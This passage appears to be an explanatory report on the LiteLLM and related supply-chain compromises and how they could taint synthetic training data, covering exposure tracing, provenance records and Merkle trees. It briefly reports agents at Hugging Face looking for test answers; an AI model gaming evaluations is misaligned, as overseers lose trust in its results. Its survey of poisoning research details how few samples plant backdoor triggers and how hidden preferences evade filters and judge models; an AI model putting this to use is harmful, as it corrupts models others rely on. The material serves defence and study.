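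The security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). One team's automated systems may download a package many times, so this is not a count of victims.

As in version 1.82.8, the malware ran whenever any Python program started on the machine. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026), citing an analysis by the security company SafeDep, reports that the malware collected data including cloud credentials, browser passwords and the model providers' keys that LiteLLM stores in its gateway database. The malware also installed a backdoor. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes credential theft, and reports that the malware could fetch and run further code from a remote source.

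Remote code loading makes it harder to rule out altered data. An analyst can examine everything in the package and still not know what else the attacker ran on a particular machine. Even if the package's own code only steals credentials, code it fetched later could have edited files.

The attacker's known behaviour suggests that the aim was to get access to AI models, either to use for free or to resell. Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which models the accounts could use. Inside LiteLLM's own systems, the attacker had mainly looked for keys to model providers. Getting access to models doesn't require changing anyone's training data, although the same credentials may also give access to data storage.

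LiteLLM published updates throughout the first day and later warned that some of them were "inaccurate or incomplete". PyTorchKR recorded an early belief that the attacker had obtained developers' tokens from the logs of an internal LiteLLM gateway exposed to the internet. Jensen and Wang instead identified the agent tool and its unrevoked master key. LiteLLM left the old updates in place and directed readers to the new account.

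On 21 October, LiteLLM stated that "All previous versions are safe". Two days later, Jensen and Wang reported that the attacker had controlled LiteLLM's repositories since 10 October. The two statements are consistent, but the assurance has to hold for any release from the eleven days before the attack became visible. LiteLLM traced the tokens that it believed the attacker could have reached, but it revoked every token for every internal system and supplier rather than rely entirely on its own tracing.

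### How the statements compare

The victims described their findings in noticeably different terms.

| Incident | Wording | What it covers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | "confirmed clean" | Older LiteLLM releases | An audit of the published files |
| TanStack, May: OpenAI | "no evidence" | User data, production systems and intellectual property | An investigation with an outside forensic firm |
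| Mistral AI package, May: LiteLLM | "not impacted" | LiteLLM's own software | The software never imports the package |
| Hugging Face, July | "no evidence of tampering" | Public models, datasets and Spaces | The first disclosure names no specific check |
| Hugging Face, July | "verified clean" | Published packages and container images | Hashes that matched the expected ones |
| LiteLLM, October | "All previous versions are safe" | Earlier LiteLLM releases | A first-day statement, made before LiteLLM finished its investigation |

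Hugging Face used "no evidence of tampering" and "verified clean" in the same sentence, so the difference is probably deliberate. A published package has an expected hash, so the company can test each file definitively. Public datasets are harder to verify as a group because their owners can legitimately change them at any time. "No evidence" means that a search found nothing, and its value depends on how thorough the search was.

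Some findings are also narrower than they first appear. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recommends separate sentences for access, modification and publication. In the July case, the agents had permission to change source code, and Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it published. A reader who saw only the second finding might assume that the agents could not have changed the code.

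Generated data resembles Hugging Face's public datasets more than its packages. A team whose gateway ran LiteLLM 1.107.0 can identify the malicious package within minutes by comparing its installed packages with published hashes, but it has no such reference for checking the answers that passed through the gateway.

In their statements, LiteLLM, OpenAI and Hugging Face do not describe checking generated samples or confirm any case of someone altering generated training data through a compromised dependency. The attackers quite likely had no interest in doing so, since the package attacks targeted credentials and the agents at Hugging Face were looking for test answers. But in March and October, malicious code ran inside gateways that may have been producing training data at the time, and it could have altered that data. Only the teams that operated those gateways could find out whether the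 answers passing through them had changed.

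## Why is it hard to tell which data were touched?

In the worked example, the team knew that its gateway had been malicious for six hours and that 25,000 samples had passed through it. A real team has to establish this from whatever records it has. Drawing up the suspect set takes six steps:

1. Identify the malicious versions of the package.
2. Find every machine that installed one, including machines that received it through another package or a ready-made image.
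3. Work out the exposure window for each machine.
4. List the generation jobs that used those machines during the window.
5. Trace the samples from those jobs forward into datasets and models.
6. Add any data that the stolen credentials could have reached.

If the team overlooks a machine, that machine's samples never enter the suspect set, and the later steps will not reveal the omission.

### Identifying the malicious versions

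A team can usually start from a published list of affected versions. After the March attack on LiteLLM, the Python advisory database listed versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 as affected (Openwall, 2026). But such a list covers only the versions that investigators already know are bad, and an attacker who could publish those two releases might also have tampered with earlier ones.

LiteLLM audited its older releases. It downloaded each published file and computed a hash that users could compare with their own copies. It scanned each file for known traces of the attack, such as the malicious startup file, then compared the contents with the matching version of the source code in its repository. LiteLLM's staff checked the last 20 versions by hand, and the security firm Veria Labs independently reviewed the result, according to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026).

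The hash is the weakest evidence of safety among the three checks. The scan depends on the team knowing what to look for. LiteLLM added another of the attackers' web addresses to its list on 26 March, two days after the attack, so teams that had already searched their network records needed to search them again.

The comparison with the source code is stronger because it can expose malicious code that nobody has seen before. It would have caught the March releases, which contained code that was never in LiteLLM's repository. It would miss malicious code that an attacker added to the repository itself, so LiteLLM also had to check its main code base.

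LiteLLM wrote that it had audited every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6, but its published list for the Python Package Index has 20 entries and goes back only to 1.81.3. A team that had installed an older release from the index would not find it on the list.

Signatures could not expose the malicious version in October, because LiteLLM's own release process had signed it. Comparing it with the official source code would have exposed it, because the attacker had built it from a different repository. But the attacker had also controlled the official repositories for eleven days, so LiteLLM had to check that source code too.

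### Finding every installation

A team may not know that it uses the package. The study by Cesarano and Monperrus, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, suggests how much software a search has to cover. They divided an AI system into roles, such as storing data or scheduling training, and used a language model to suggest open-source projects for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI company's engineering blog, documented its use in production. They then used each project's package manager to find its dependencies.

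The 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the 11,508 packages they pull in add another 309 million, so a team gets nearly four extra lines for every line it chooses. The true total is higher because the count excludes transitive dependencies for C and C++ projects and software that a program needs only when it runs, such as graphics drivers. Most of the transitive packages come from shared infrastructure, including software for running containers and collecting logs. A search limited to the team's generation scripts would miss these packages.

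A list of dependencies shows what a machine might have installed. If the list doesn't pin versions, the version installed depends on when the installer ran, so two machines set up from the same list an hour apart on 24 March could have ended up with different releases of LiteLLM.

The quickest check is to use the package installer to look up the current version of LiteLLM, but that version may have been installed after the attack. Many generation jobs also run on rented machines that no longer exist by the time the investigation begins.

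To help find past installations, LiteLLM offered two scripts, written by a community member, that search the logs of automated build jobs for the malicious version numbers. If a log has expired, or the script lacks permission to read it, the script treats the job as having no match. A team that had lost all its logs would therefore get the same "No matches found" as a team that never installed the package. The scripts can also miss a job that started from a ready-made image, because the installation happened earlier, when the image was built.

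Images cause a further problem because labels such as "latest", which pointed to a malicious image in October, move from one release to the next. A configuration file that specifies "latest" is the same before, during and after the attack, so it does not show which image the machine ran. A machine that downloaded the malicious image may keep it in a local cache and run it again weeks later. A team that downloads "latest" again to be safe may overwrite the only evidence that it had the malicious image. The image's hash would identify it, but only if the team recorded the hash when the job ran.

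### Setting the exposure window

Even the public timeline of an attack can be uncertain. LiteLLM reported that the March releases were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* puts the second release at 10:52 and the attack's discovery by researchers at the company FutureSearch at 11:48. The Python advisory credits a FutureSearch employee with reporting the attack. If all these times are right, the index quarantined the releases at about 11:19, before the person credited with reporting them had found them. More likely, one of the times is wrong or the 40 minutes is a loose estimate.

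Dholakia and Jaff add that LiteLLM and the index had deleted the releases by 16:00, which is probably why LiteLLM's warning to users covered the period up to then. At the worked example's rate of 4,167 samples an hour, a 40-minute window contains about 2,800 samples, while one from 10:39 to 16:00 contains about 22,300. Starting with the widest credible window is safer, because the team can remove samples from it later if better records turn up.

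The team needs to know when each program started and stopped, as well as when the installer ran, because a Python program loads a package into memory when it imports it. A gateway that was already running when the malicious release arrived would normally have kept using the old, clean code until someone restarted it. Similarly, after the team replaces the malicious release on disk, a gateway that has already loaded it keeps using the malicious code in memory until it is restarted.

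### Listing the jobs that ran

A job on a clean machine can still be exposed if it sent its requests through a malicious gateway elsewhere. Several teams in a company may share one gateway, so the list of exposed jobs has to include every job that called it. Investigators cannot rely on the gateway's request log to find these jobs. They can compare it with the job scheduler's records and the model provider's bill, if they still have them and can match the times.

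The list could be shorter if the team knew what the malware had done on each machine. For example, jobs on a machine where the malware stole credentials and then stopped would be less worrying. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Tan, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of an attack an investigator can reconstruct from logs.

The SynthChain dataset covers seven attacks modelled on real incidents, carried out on Windows and Linux machines that were also doing ordinary work. Two attacks used Python packages with names resembling those of popular ones, and two used malicious JavaScript packages. The others used a tampered installer for business software, stolen credentials for a build pipeline, and an AI model with a hidden backdoor. The dataset has about 590,000 events from 11 types of log, including records of program launches,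 system messages and network connections. Researchers went through the logs by hand and marked 2,919 records that contained traces of an attack. In one of the JavaScript attacks, they marked only 51 of 188,270 records.

They then tested whether software could find the main steps of each attack: installing the package, using a credential, downloading more code, connecting to an outside server and sending data out.

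| Logs available | Attacks tested | Expected steps found |
|---|---|---|
| One source, average | 6 | 26.3% |
| One source, best choice | 6 | 39.1% |
| Two sources, best pair | 3 | 63.6% |
| All available sources | 7 | 48.1% |

The figures for two log sources and for the full set cover different attacks, which is the only reason two sources appear to do better. Tan and colleagues report that a good pair improves reconstruction about 1.6 times over the best single source, but this compares results from three attacks with results from six, and the three may have been easier. The results for the full set are a better guide to different kinds of attack, though they ranged from 25% to 75% of the steps reconstructed.

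Connecting the steps was harder than finding them. The software could not fully trace any of the eight links between consecutive steps. In four cases, the later step followed within 2 to 40 minutes, which made a connection plausible. In the other four, the steps were 1.8 to 145 hours apart, and nothing in the logs connected them.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are lower bounds. They re-examined 14 of the steps the software had missed and found that its rules had been too cautious in ten, while the other four were ambiguous. When they instead counted the traces they had marked by hand, 37 of 47 attack steps had left some evidence.

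The attackers left traces in all 31 steps in which they got in, ran code, stayed on the machine, contacted their server or sent data out. They did so in only six of the 16 steps in which they explored the machine, gathered data or looked for credentials, and most of the other ten took place entirely in memory. None of the seven attacks rewrote a model's answers, but a malicious gateway would also do this in memory, so it may leave just as few traces. A team may well be able to prove that malware arrived and contacted its operator but still have no basis for removing any of that machine's jobs from the list.

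### Following samples into datasets and models

A sample's lineage is the chain from everything that produced it to everything derived from it. Following it forward is hard because samples rarely stay in the file where the pipeline first wrote them. Other software merges them with data from elsewhere, shuffles them and converts them to the training format, often dropping the time they were generated. Even if a sample is in the final collection, a model may not have trained on it. Arcee's Trinity model, for example, trained on only part of its data mix.

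The suspect set can also grow at this stage. If each of the 25,000 suspect samples in the worked example seeded ten new ones, the team would have another 250,000 to consider, even if it generated them months later on clean software. If a student model trained on suspect samples later became a teacher, everything it generated would belong in the set too.

Deduplication can even affect samples from outside the exposure window. Suppose the malicious gateway altered a sample on the third day, and on the eighth day the clean pipeline generated a good sample that closely resembled it. Deduplication might discard the good one as a near-copy, and deleting all 25,000 suspect samples would not bring it back. To find such losses, the team needs the rejected samples from the whole run.

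Cesarano and Monperrus argue that the AI software supply chain lacks four properties, including traceability, the ability to list everything an artifact came from and everything derived from it. Their example is LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images that developers used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in the dataset and recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. No software linked the dataset to those models, so nobody could list them automatically. Records often stop where data pass from one company to another, and companies may have commercial or legal reasons for not sharing their records.

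An outsider cannot confirm that a trained model is what its producer claims. An independent party can often check ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing hashes. This check doesn't work for models because two training runs with the same data and settings produce different weights, so a mismatch does not show that anyone tampered with the model. Generated text has a similar problem because a clean rerun will often produce different answers.

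Versioning means recording a known combination of a system's parts so that the whole system can be restored later. A pipeline may rely on undeclared dependencies between parts, such as a prompt template that works only with one model's way of formatting answers, and the model may change without notice. The KTH researchers cite a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% within three months, and users could not go back to the earlier version. If a provider updated the teacher model during the exposure window, the team might mistake the update's effects for tampering, or attribute the effects of real tampering to the update.

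AI systems often keep returning plausible answers after something has gone wrong, and the usual monitoring covers speed and error rates, so the fault can go unnoticed. Even a noticed fault can be hard to trace. Cesarano and Monperrus imagine a system that gives worse answers after its search index, output filter and instructions all change within two weeks. Unless each answer carries a record of the versions that produced it, the operator cannot tell which change was responsible. A data team has the same difficulty if it upgraded its grader on the day the malicious gateway arrived.

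The researchers measured the size of the software stack, but they support their claims about the four gaps with argument and examples. Their study therefore does not show how often each gap causes an investigation to fail. The gaps would be less severe for a team that runs its whole pipeline in-house and keeps good records.

### Adding what stolen credentials could reach

One stolen credential can lead to others, so a list of the keys on the infected machine may understate what the thief could reach. Jensen and Wang explain how the attacker in October got from the repository owner's token to those of the two engineers. GitHub issues this kind of token after the user completes two-factor login, so the attacker did not face the extra checks that normally protect sensitive actions. The attacker used the owner's token to extract the secrets available to LiteLLM's automated build jobs, and those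 secrets also gave access to several other internal systems.

LiteLLM assumed that somebody had stolen every credential in the company, and removed every account from its GitHub organisation except one it was confident was safe. A data team that made the same assumption would have to suspect every file that any of its credentials could change. It could then clear files by checking them against well-protected hashes or backups. Access logs would also help, but some storage services don't record changes to individual files unless the customer has turned this on in advance.

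Investigators sometimes estimate the reach of an attack from outside. In August 2026, the security company CloudSEK (2026) said it had identified more than 2,500 organisations that the March attack on LiteLLM may have affected, along with 434,000 automated software pipelines. CloudSEK seems to have linked leaked credentials to organisations through details such as email addresses and server names. CPO Magazine reports that some credentials had no such details, which made them hard to link to anyone.

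CloudSEK described its figures as "reconstructed exposure" and warned that they did not prove that every listed organisation was compromised or every credential stolen. SecurityWeek left this warning out of its headline, *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. SC Media used a similar headline, *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), but added in the text that the figures need independent verification.

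An estimate like this can give a team reason to investigate, but it cannot identify suspect samples, because CloudSEK could not see which jobs an organisation was running or what its credentials gave access to. An organisation missing from the list may still be affected, since some of the unattributed credentials might belong to it.

### What "no evidence of alteration" is worth

Suppose the team completes all six steps, searches its logs and finds no sign that anyone altered a sample. The more likely an alteration was to show up in the logs, the more reassuring this finding is. The team can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much the finding lowers the probability that a sample was altered.

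Let *p* be the probability of alteration before the search, and *d* the probability that the logs would reveal an alteration if one had taken place. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of alteration is:

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose the prior probability that the data were altered is 5%, and that logs would show an alteration 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 teams in this position, 50 would have altered data. Of those, 30 would find the alteration in their logs and 20 would not. The 950 teams with unaltered data would also find nothing. So 970 teams would find nothing, and 20 of them, about 2.1%, would have altered data.

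If a search of the logs would detect an alteration only 10% of the time, it would find five of the 50 cases and miss 45. Among the 995 teams that found nothing, those 45 make up about 4.5%, so finding nothing barely lowers the probability of alteration from the original 5%. The team's report could still use the same words as a report on the better search. The search would have to detect alterations 90% of the time to lower the probability to about 0.5%.

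All of these inputs are illustrative. The calculation also assumes that logs never show signs of an alteration that did not happen. The result is the probability that somebody altered the data at all, not an estimate of how many samples they changed.

The value of *d* is the hardest to justify. The 48.1% from SynthChain can't be used for *d* because it is the share of attack steps that software found across seven attacks, none of which rewrote generated answers. A team could get a rough estimate by altering some answers on a test copy of its pipeline and checking whether the changes show up in its logs, but the estimate would cover only the kinds of alteration the team tried.

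A further search helps most when it uses evidence that the malware could not have influenced. If the team also checked the provider's billing records, with their own independent 60% chance of revealing an alteration, finding nothing in either place would lower the probability of an alteration from 5% to about 0.8%. Searching a second log written by the same malicious gateway would help much less, because code that hid a change from one log could have hidden it from both.

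## How few altered samples can change a model?

The number of altered samples needed to change a model determines how sensitive a check has to be. In the worked example, the malicious gateway altered 250 of 1,000,000 samples, or 0.025%. If 250 samples can change a student model, a check that detects tampering only when it affects at least 1% of the dataset would pass data that is unsafe to train on.

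The number of altered samples an attacker needs depends on the kind of change they want. A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, which can be a particular word, phrase or topic. A broader change, such as a bias toward one politician, can affect answers on many subjects. An attacker may also want to make the model worse at its intended tasks.

### Narrow triggers

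*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) challenged the idea that larger training datasets are safer from poisoning. Researchers had implied this by describing poisoning as a percentage of the training data.

The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training. They used the standard amount of text, about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed each dataset with 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded random gibberish. Counting repeats and some variations in dataset size, they trained 72 models.

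With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after a trigger and wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Generated data often goes into fine-tuning, where the researchers found a similar pattern. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples. At all three sizes, the model switched more than 80% of the time once the dataset contained somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. A formula fitted to the results gives the success rate for *k* poisoned samples in a dataset of *n*:

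success rate = (2/*n*)^*r*, where *r* = 0.9^*k*

According to this formula, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned samples in a dataset of 100,000 than in a dataset of 1,000 to achieve the same success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have produced another formula. The training settings mattered more than the size of the dataset. With 1,000 samples, lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned samples needed from 20 to 90.

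The 250 altered samples in the worked example would therefore be enough for a simple trigger if the attacker had written them for that purpose. The pipeline produces 250 samples in under four minutes.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result for attacks that make a model reveal private data from its fine-tuning. An attack with 100 poisoned samples worked about equally well on datasets of 2,500 to 10,000 samples, and 50 poisoned samples were often enough.

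The largest model in the 250-document experiment had 13 billion parameters, so Banerjee and Aarne go beyond the evidence when they take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison models of any size. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that producing gibberish, as the poisoned models did, is much simpler than stealing data, so the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

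Clean training after the poisoning can also weaken a trigger. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo on 100 examples of the correct behaviour, the trigger's success rate fell below 30%. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests created a trigger that worked over 90% of the time, but later training on clean preference data deactivated it.

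In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more harmful behaviour could survive such training. They tried to make an agent carry out one harmful action whenever a trigger appeared. They poisoned only the pretraining data, the large body of text a model learns from first, and then trained the models on clean data in three stages to turn them into agents that operate a computer. They assumed the attacker knew nothing about the training recipe.

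With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the largest model (4 billion parameters) took the action at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was one that can occur naturally in a user's request. For an artificial trigger, the figure was 10.5%. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish, the artificial trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run.

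The two results are compatible because Hu and colleagues set a harder task and continued training on clean data afterward. The effect of a given number of samples also depends heavily on how the attacker wrote them. With the natural trigger, the attack's success rate fell from 92.7% to 3.2% when the same number of poisoned documents was written in a different style. In both studies, the poisoned models performed normally without the trigger. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one.

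### When clean data strengthens the poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where clean data makes a poison work. It is therefore unsafe to assume that clean data at worst leaves a poison as strong as it was.

In the main experiment, researchers instructed a teacher model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for users who introduced themselves as Michael. They kept only the responses that were lists of numbers, so the data contained no German. A student model trained on 5,000 of these samples never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the same teacher had written for other users without the German instruction. A new student trained on the combined data answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

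Clarke and colleagues suggest that when a student is trained only on poisoned samples, the data don't show whether German goes with the name Michael or with number lists, because the name and the lists always appear together. Training tends to make small adjustments, and linking German to the lists takes a smaller adjustment than linking it to the name. That link has no effect in ordinary conversation, which contains no number lists. Clean samples contain number lists without any trace of the German teacher, so when they are included, the name becomes the better explanation for the German.

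A simple statistical model expresses this as a formula for *L*, the share of the teacher's trait that the student shows when the trigger is present:

*L* = 1 / [1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *qm*)]

Here *p* is the number of poisoned samples and *m* the number of clean ones. The value of *q* ranges from 0, if the clean samples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, if they involve the same task. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500 for *a* and *c*, 5,000 poisoned samples alone give an *L* of about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean samples of the same task raises it to about 76%, close to the measured 72%.

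With 100,000 clean samples, the student still needed about 500 poisoned ones before it began to learn the trait. The effect also weakened when there was so much clean data that a training batch (the group of samples used for each adjustment) contained fewer than one poisoned sample on average. In the worked example, one sample in 4,000 is altered, so most batches would contain none.

A team therefore can't show that suspicious samples are safe by training a test model on those samples alone. A trigger that had no effect in the test may start to work once the team mixes the samples with the rest of its data. Clean data strengthened the effect most when it shared the altered samples' task and format, as other samples from the same pipeline are likely to do.

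### Traits hidden in unrelated data

The number lists in this experiment rely on subliminal learning, the effect mentioned earlier in which students picked up a teacher's favourite animal from number sequences. Cloud and colleagues, who first described it in 2025, removed every answer that contained anything except numbers, and the students never saw the instruction that gave the teacher its preference. The same method can pass on harmful traits.

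Cloud and colleagues also have a theory of why a shared base model matters. A small training step that brings the student's lists closer to the teacher's also tends to bring the student's other behaviour closer, because both models started with the same parameters. The argument covers only a single step, but real training takes many.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters. In the paper's experiments, the effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when the whole model was trained. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals with the system prompt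 used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

Other studies suggest that LoRA is only one of several causes. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also found that the effect is usually absent when the whole model is trained. But it appeared strongly when training penalised large changes to the model, which LoRA does indirectly, and it grew with more data. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that traits passed on much more reliably, and did not require LoRA, when the bias was created by adjusting the teacher's internal activity instead of giving it an instruction. A team that trains all of its student's parameters is probably at lower risk from an instruction added by a malicious gateway, but can't rule the effect out.

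These experiments normally use thousands of samples that all come from the biased teacher. Without a trigger, the effect is easy to dilute. Clarke and colleagues cite a study in which the bias nearly stopped transferring when an unbiased teacher supplied a quarter of the data.

### Poison that survives filtering

If the teacher and student had to share a base model, an attacker would face a serious obstacle, since many teams use teacher models from other developers. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed that a trait can also pass between unrelated models if the data is less narrow than lists of numbers.

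The prompts were 52,000 ordinary instructions, such as "Explain what an API is". The teacher model was told to answer briefly and had hidden instructions to favour one of four targets, including Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom. A filter using about 100 search patterns and a judge model then removed any answer that referred to the target or seemed favourable to it. Most of the remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise.

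Students from several model families still learned the preference. When the teacher was Google's Gemma 3, the student was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the target was Reagan, the student named Reagan in about 80% of its answers about its favourite figures. Models trained on clean data almost never named the target.

The researchers tried 11 defences on the data, and none reliably stopped the attack. They told one judge model exactly how the attack worked and what its target was, but it flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned samples. A judge without this information flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. Having another model paraphrase every answer usually weakened the preference without removing it. For Reagan, paraphrasing cut the rate from 80% to 60% in GPT-4.1 and from 78% to 24% in the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini. But for the United Kingdom, the rate in GPT-4.1 Mini rose from 36% to 52%.

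Filters worked against cruder attacks. The same kinds of judge caught every sample in a dataset where the poison used an unusual trigger word, and they detected data that gave a model a Hitler persona. A clean filter result therefore helps rule out clumsy tampering but is only weak evidence against carefully hidden tampering.

### Counts and percentages

In *Phantom Transfer*, the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned samples. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned samples out of 5,000 had about the same effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues, however, found that the absolute number mattered and the percentage hardly did.

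The likely reason is that clean data counteracts a broad preference but not a trigger. If an attacker wants a model to favour Reagan in every conversation, each clean sample is evidence against that preference. But clean samples do not teach the model to ignore a rare trigger phrase, because they do not contain it.

Openly biased text can shift a model's preference even at a smaller share of the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes adding biased public comments that made up 0.1% of pretraining tokens. A model with 65 million parameters then chose the option the comments favoured 73.9% of the time, up from 55.3%. Fine-tuning removed more than half of this shift, and models with 709 million parameters or more kept less than 15% of it.

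Damage to overall quality also depends on the percentage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse a model predicts clean text when part of its training data is corrupted. Smaller poisoned fractions did less damage. The damage, Δ, followed a power law, Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*, where ε is the poisoned fraction and the constants *C* and *a* vary with the size of the model and the length of training. The researchers deliberately used larger fractions than studies of triggers do. An attacker who altered 0.025% of a dataset would be unlikely to reduce the model's quality noticeably this way.

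| Change | Quantity in experiments | What a team might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger | 50–90 samples in fine-tuning; 250 documents in pretraining | Normal behaviour and benchmark scores until the trigger appears |
| Trigger for a harmful action that survives later training | About 500,000 documents; 2,500 barely worked | The same |
| Hidden preference | A large share of the dataset | A consistent bias, if someone asks about the right subject |
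| Loss of quality | A larger share than triggers need | Lower scores on ordinary tests |

Banerjee and Aarne consider lost capability and political bias relatively easy to detect by testing the model. *Phantom Transfer* only partly supports this. A judge model always flagged poisoned models from their answers to direct questions about their preferences, but it also flagged 30% of clean models. An automated audit that asked more general questions could barely distinguish poisoned models from clean ones.

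### What a brief compromise could achieve

Most of these researchers designed the whole dataset and chose how to train on it. An attacker inside a gateway for six hours can read the prompts and alter the answers, but may not know how the team will filter the answers, what other data it will add or how it will train the student model.

The results on simple triggers carry over best, because the attacker does not need to know the size of the final dataset. Banerjee and Aarne describe a real case from 2025 in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who had no access to DeepSeek's training process, planted text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on this text, and users could then bypass the model's safety rules.

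The pipeline itself would make the attack harder. If it discards 68% of candidates, as the SQL pipeline did, the attacker has to alter about 780 answers for 250 to get through, assuming the filters treat altered answers like any others. Deduplication would remove altered answers that were too similar, so the attacker would also have to vary them. That would take more preparation than the credential theft seen in 2026.

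When the student trains on the data also matters, because later clean training may weaken a trigger. Fine-tuning data usually has less training after it than pretraining data does. The attacker cannot choose the stage, but someone who compromises a fine-tuning data pipeline has an advantage over someone who plants documents on the web.

An attacker would find it much harder to instill hidden preferences in six hours. Even if the malicious code altered all 25,000 samples in that window, they would make up only 2.5% of the dataset, far less than in the main *Phantom Transfer* experiments, where every sample was poisoned.

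But this calculation assumes that the pipeline generates every kind of sample at an even rate. Many teams generate one subject at a time, so the six hours might have produced all of their medical questions. If the team then trained a specialised medical model on those questions alone, the poisoned share could rise from 2.5% to 100%. In a general model, the subject might act as a trigger, so that the unwanted behaviour appears only on medical questions. Clarke and colleagues raise this possibility for student models that learn from several specialised teacher models, where one teacher's unwanted trait might appear only in that teacher's field. The team therefore needs to work out the suspect share for each subject and each training run, as well as for the whole dataset.

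## What can provenance records prove?

A team needs a provenance record for each sample to work out which subjects and training runs its suspect samples reached. Each record gives the sample's inputs, model, software versions, settings and time of generation. The team has to write these records as it generates the samples, because it may be unable to recover the details later.

### What a record should contain

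| Item | What the team can do with it later |
|---|---|
| Seed, and any earlier samples it came from | Find everything derived from a suspect sample |
| Prompt as sent, and the template version | Check that the prompt matches the template |
| Model and version | Avoid mistaking a model update for tampering |
| Sampling settings and random seed | Rerun the step under the same conditions |
| Raw response | Repeat the parsing and filtering on clean software |
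| Software environment | Find the samples that a malicious package could have reached |
| Filter decision, with any score | Look for good samples that a tampered filter dropped |
| Time | Match the sample to the exposure window |
| Hash of each intermediate output | Find the first step at which a rerun gives a different result |

The teacher's raw response is probably the most valuable item in a provenance record, because a team can use it to redo every later step on clean software and compare the results. A team that has only the finished sample cannot tell whether the teacher, the parser or a malicious package wrote a particular sentence.

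The software environment entry should describe what was running, which may differ from what was installed. The pipeline should therefore record the hash of every package when each program starts, along with the hash of any prebuilt image.

A model's name is also too vague. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a model can keep its name after quantisation, a form of compression that stores its parameters less precisely and can change its answers. A team that runs its own teacher can record a hash of the exact parameters and the serving software's version, but a team that uses a hosted model can record only what the provider reports. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest contracts that tie the provider to an identified snapshot of the model, but customers cannot enforce this without the provider's agreement.

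The records should also cover rejected candidates. If the pipeline in the worked example kept 32% of its candidates, it generated about 3.1 million of them to get 1,000,000 samples. At 10 kilobytes per candidate for the prompt, response and details, the full record would take up about 31 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

### Hashes and Merkle trees

A single hash of the whole dataset would show that something had changed, but not which sample. Checking one sample would also require the entire file. Hashing every sample separately solves both problems, but the team must then protect a million hashes. A Merkle tree reduces them to one hash, called the root.

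For a dataset of four samples, A, B, C and D, the software builds the tree in three steps:

1. It hashes each sample, which gives *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.
2. It joins *a* to *b* and hashes the result, which gives *ab*. It does the same with *c* and *d* to get *cd*.
3. It joins *ab* to *cd* and hashes the result, which gives the root.

If somebody changes one word of C, then *c* changes, so *cd* changes, and so does the root. The hashes *a*, *b*, *d* and *ab* stay the same. A team that kept the original tree can therefore find the change by rebuilding the tree and following the mismatches down from the root to C.

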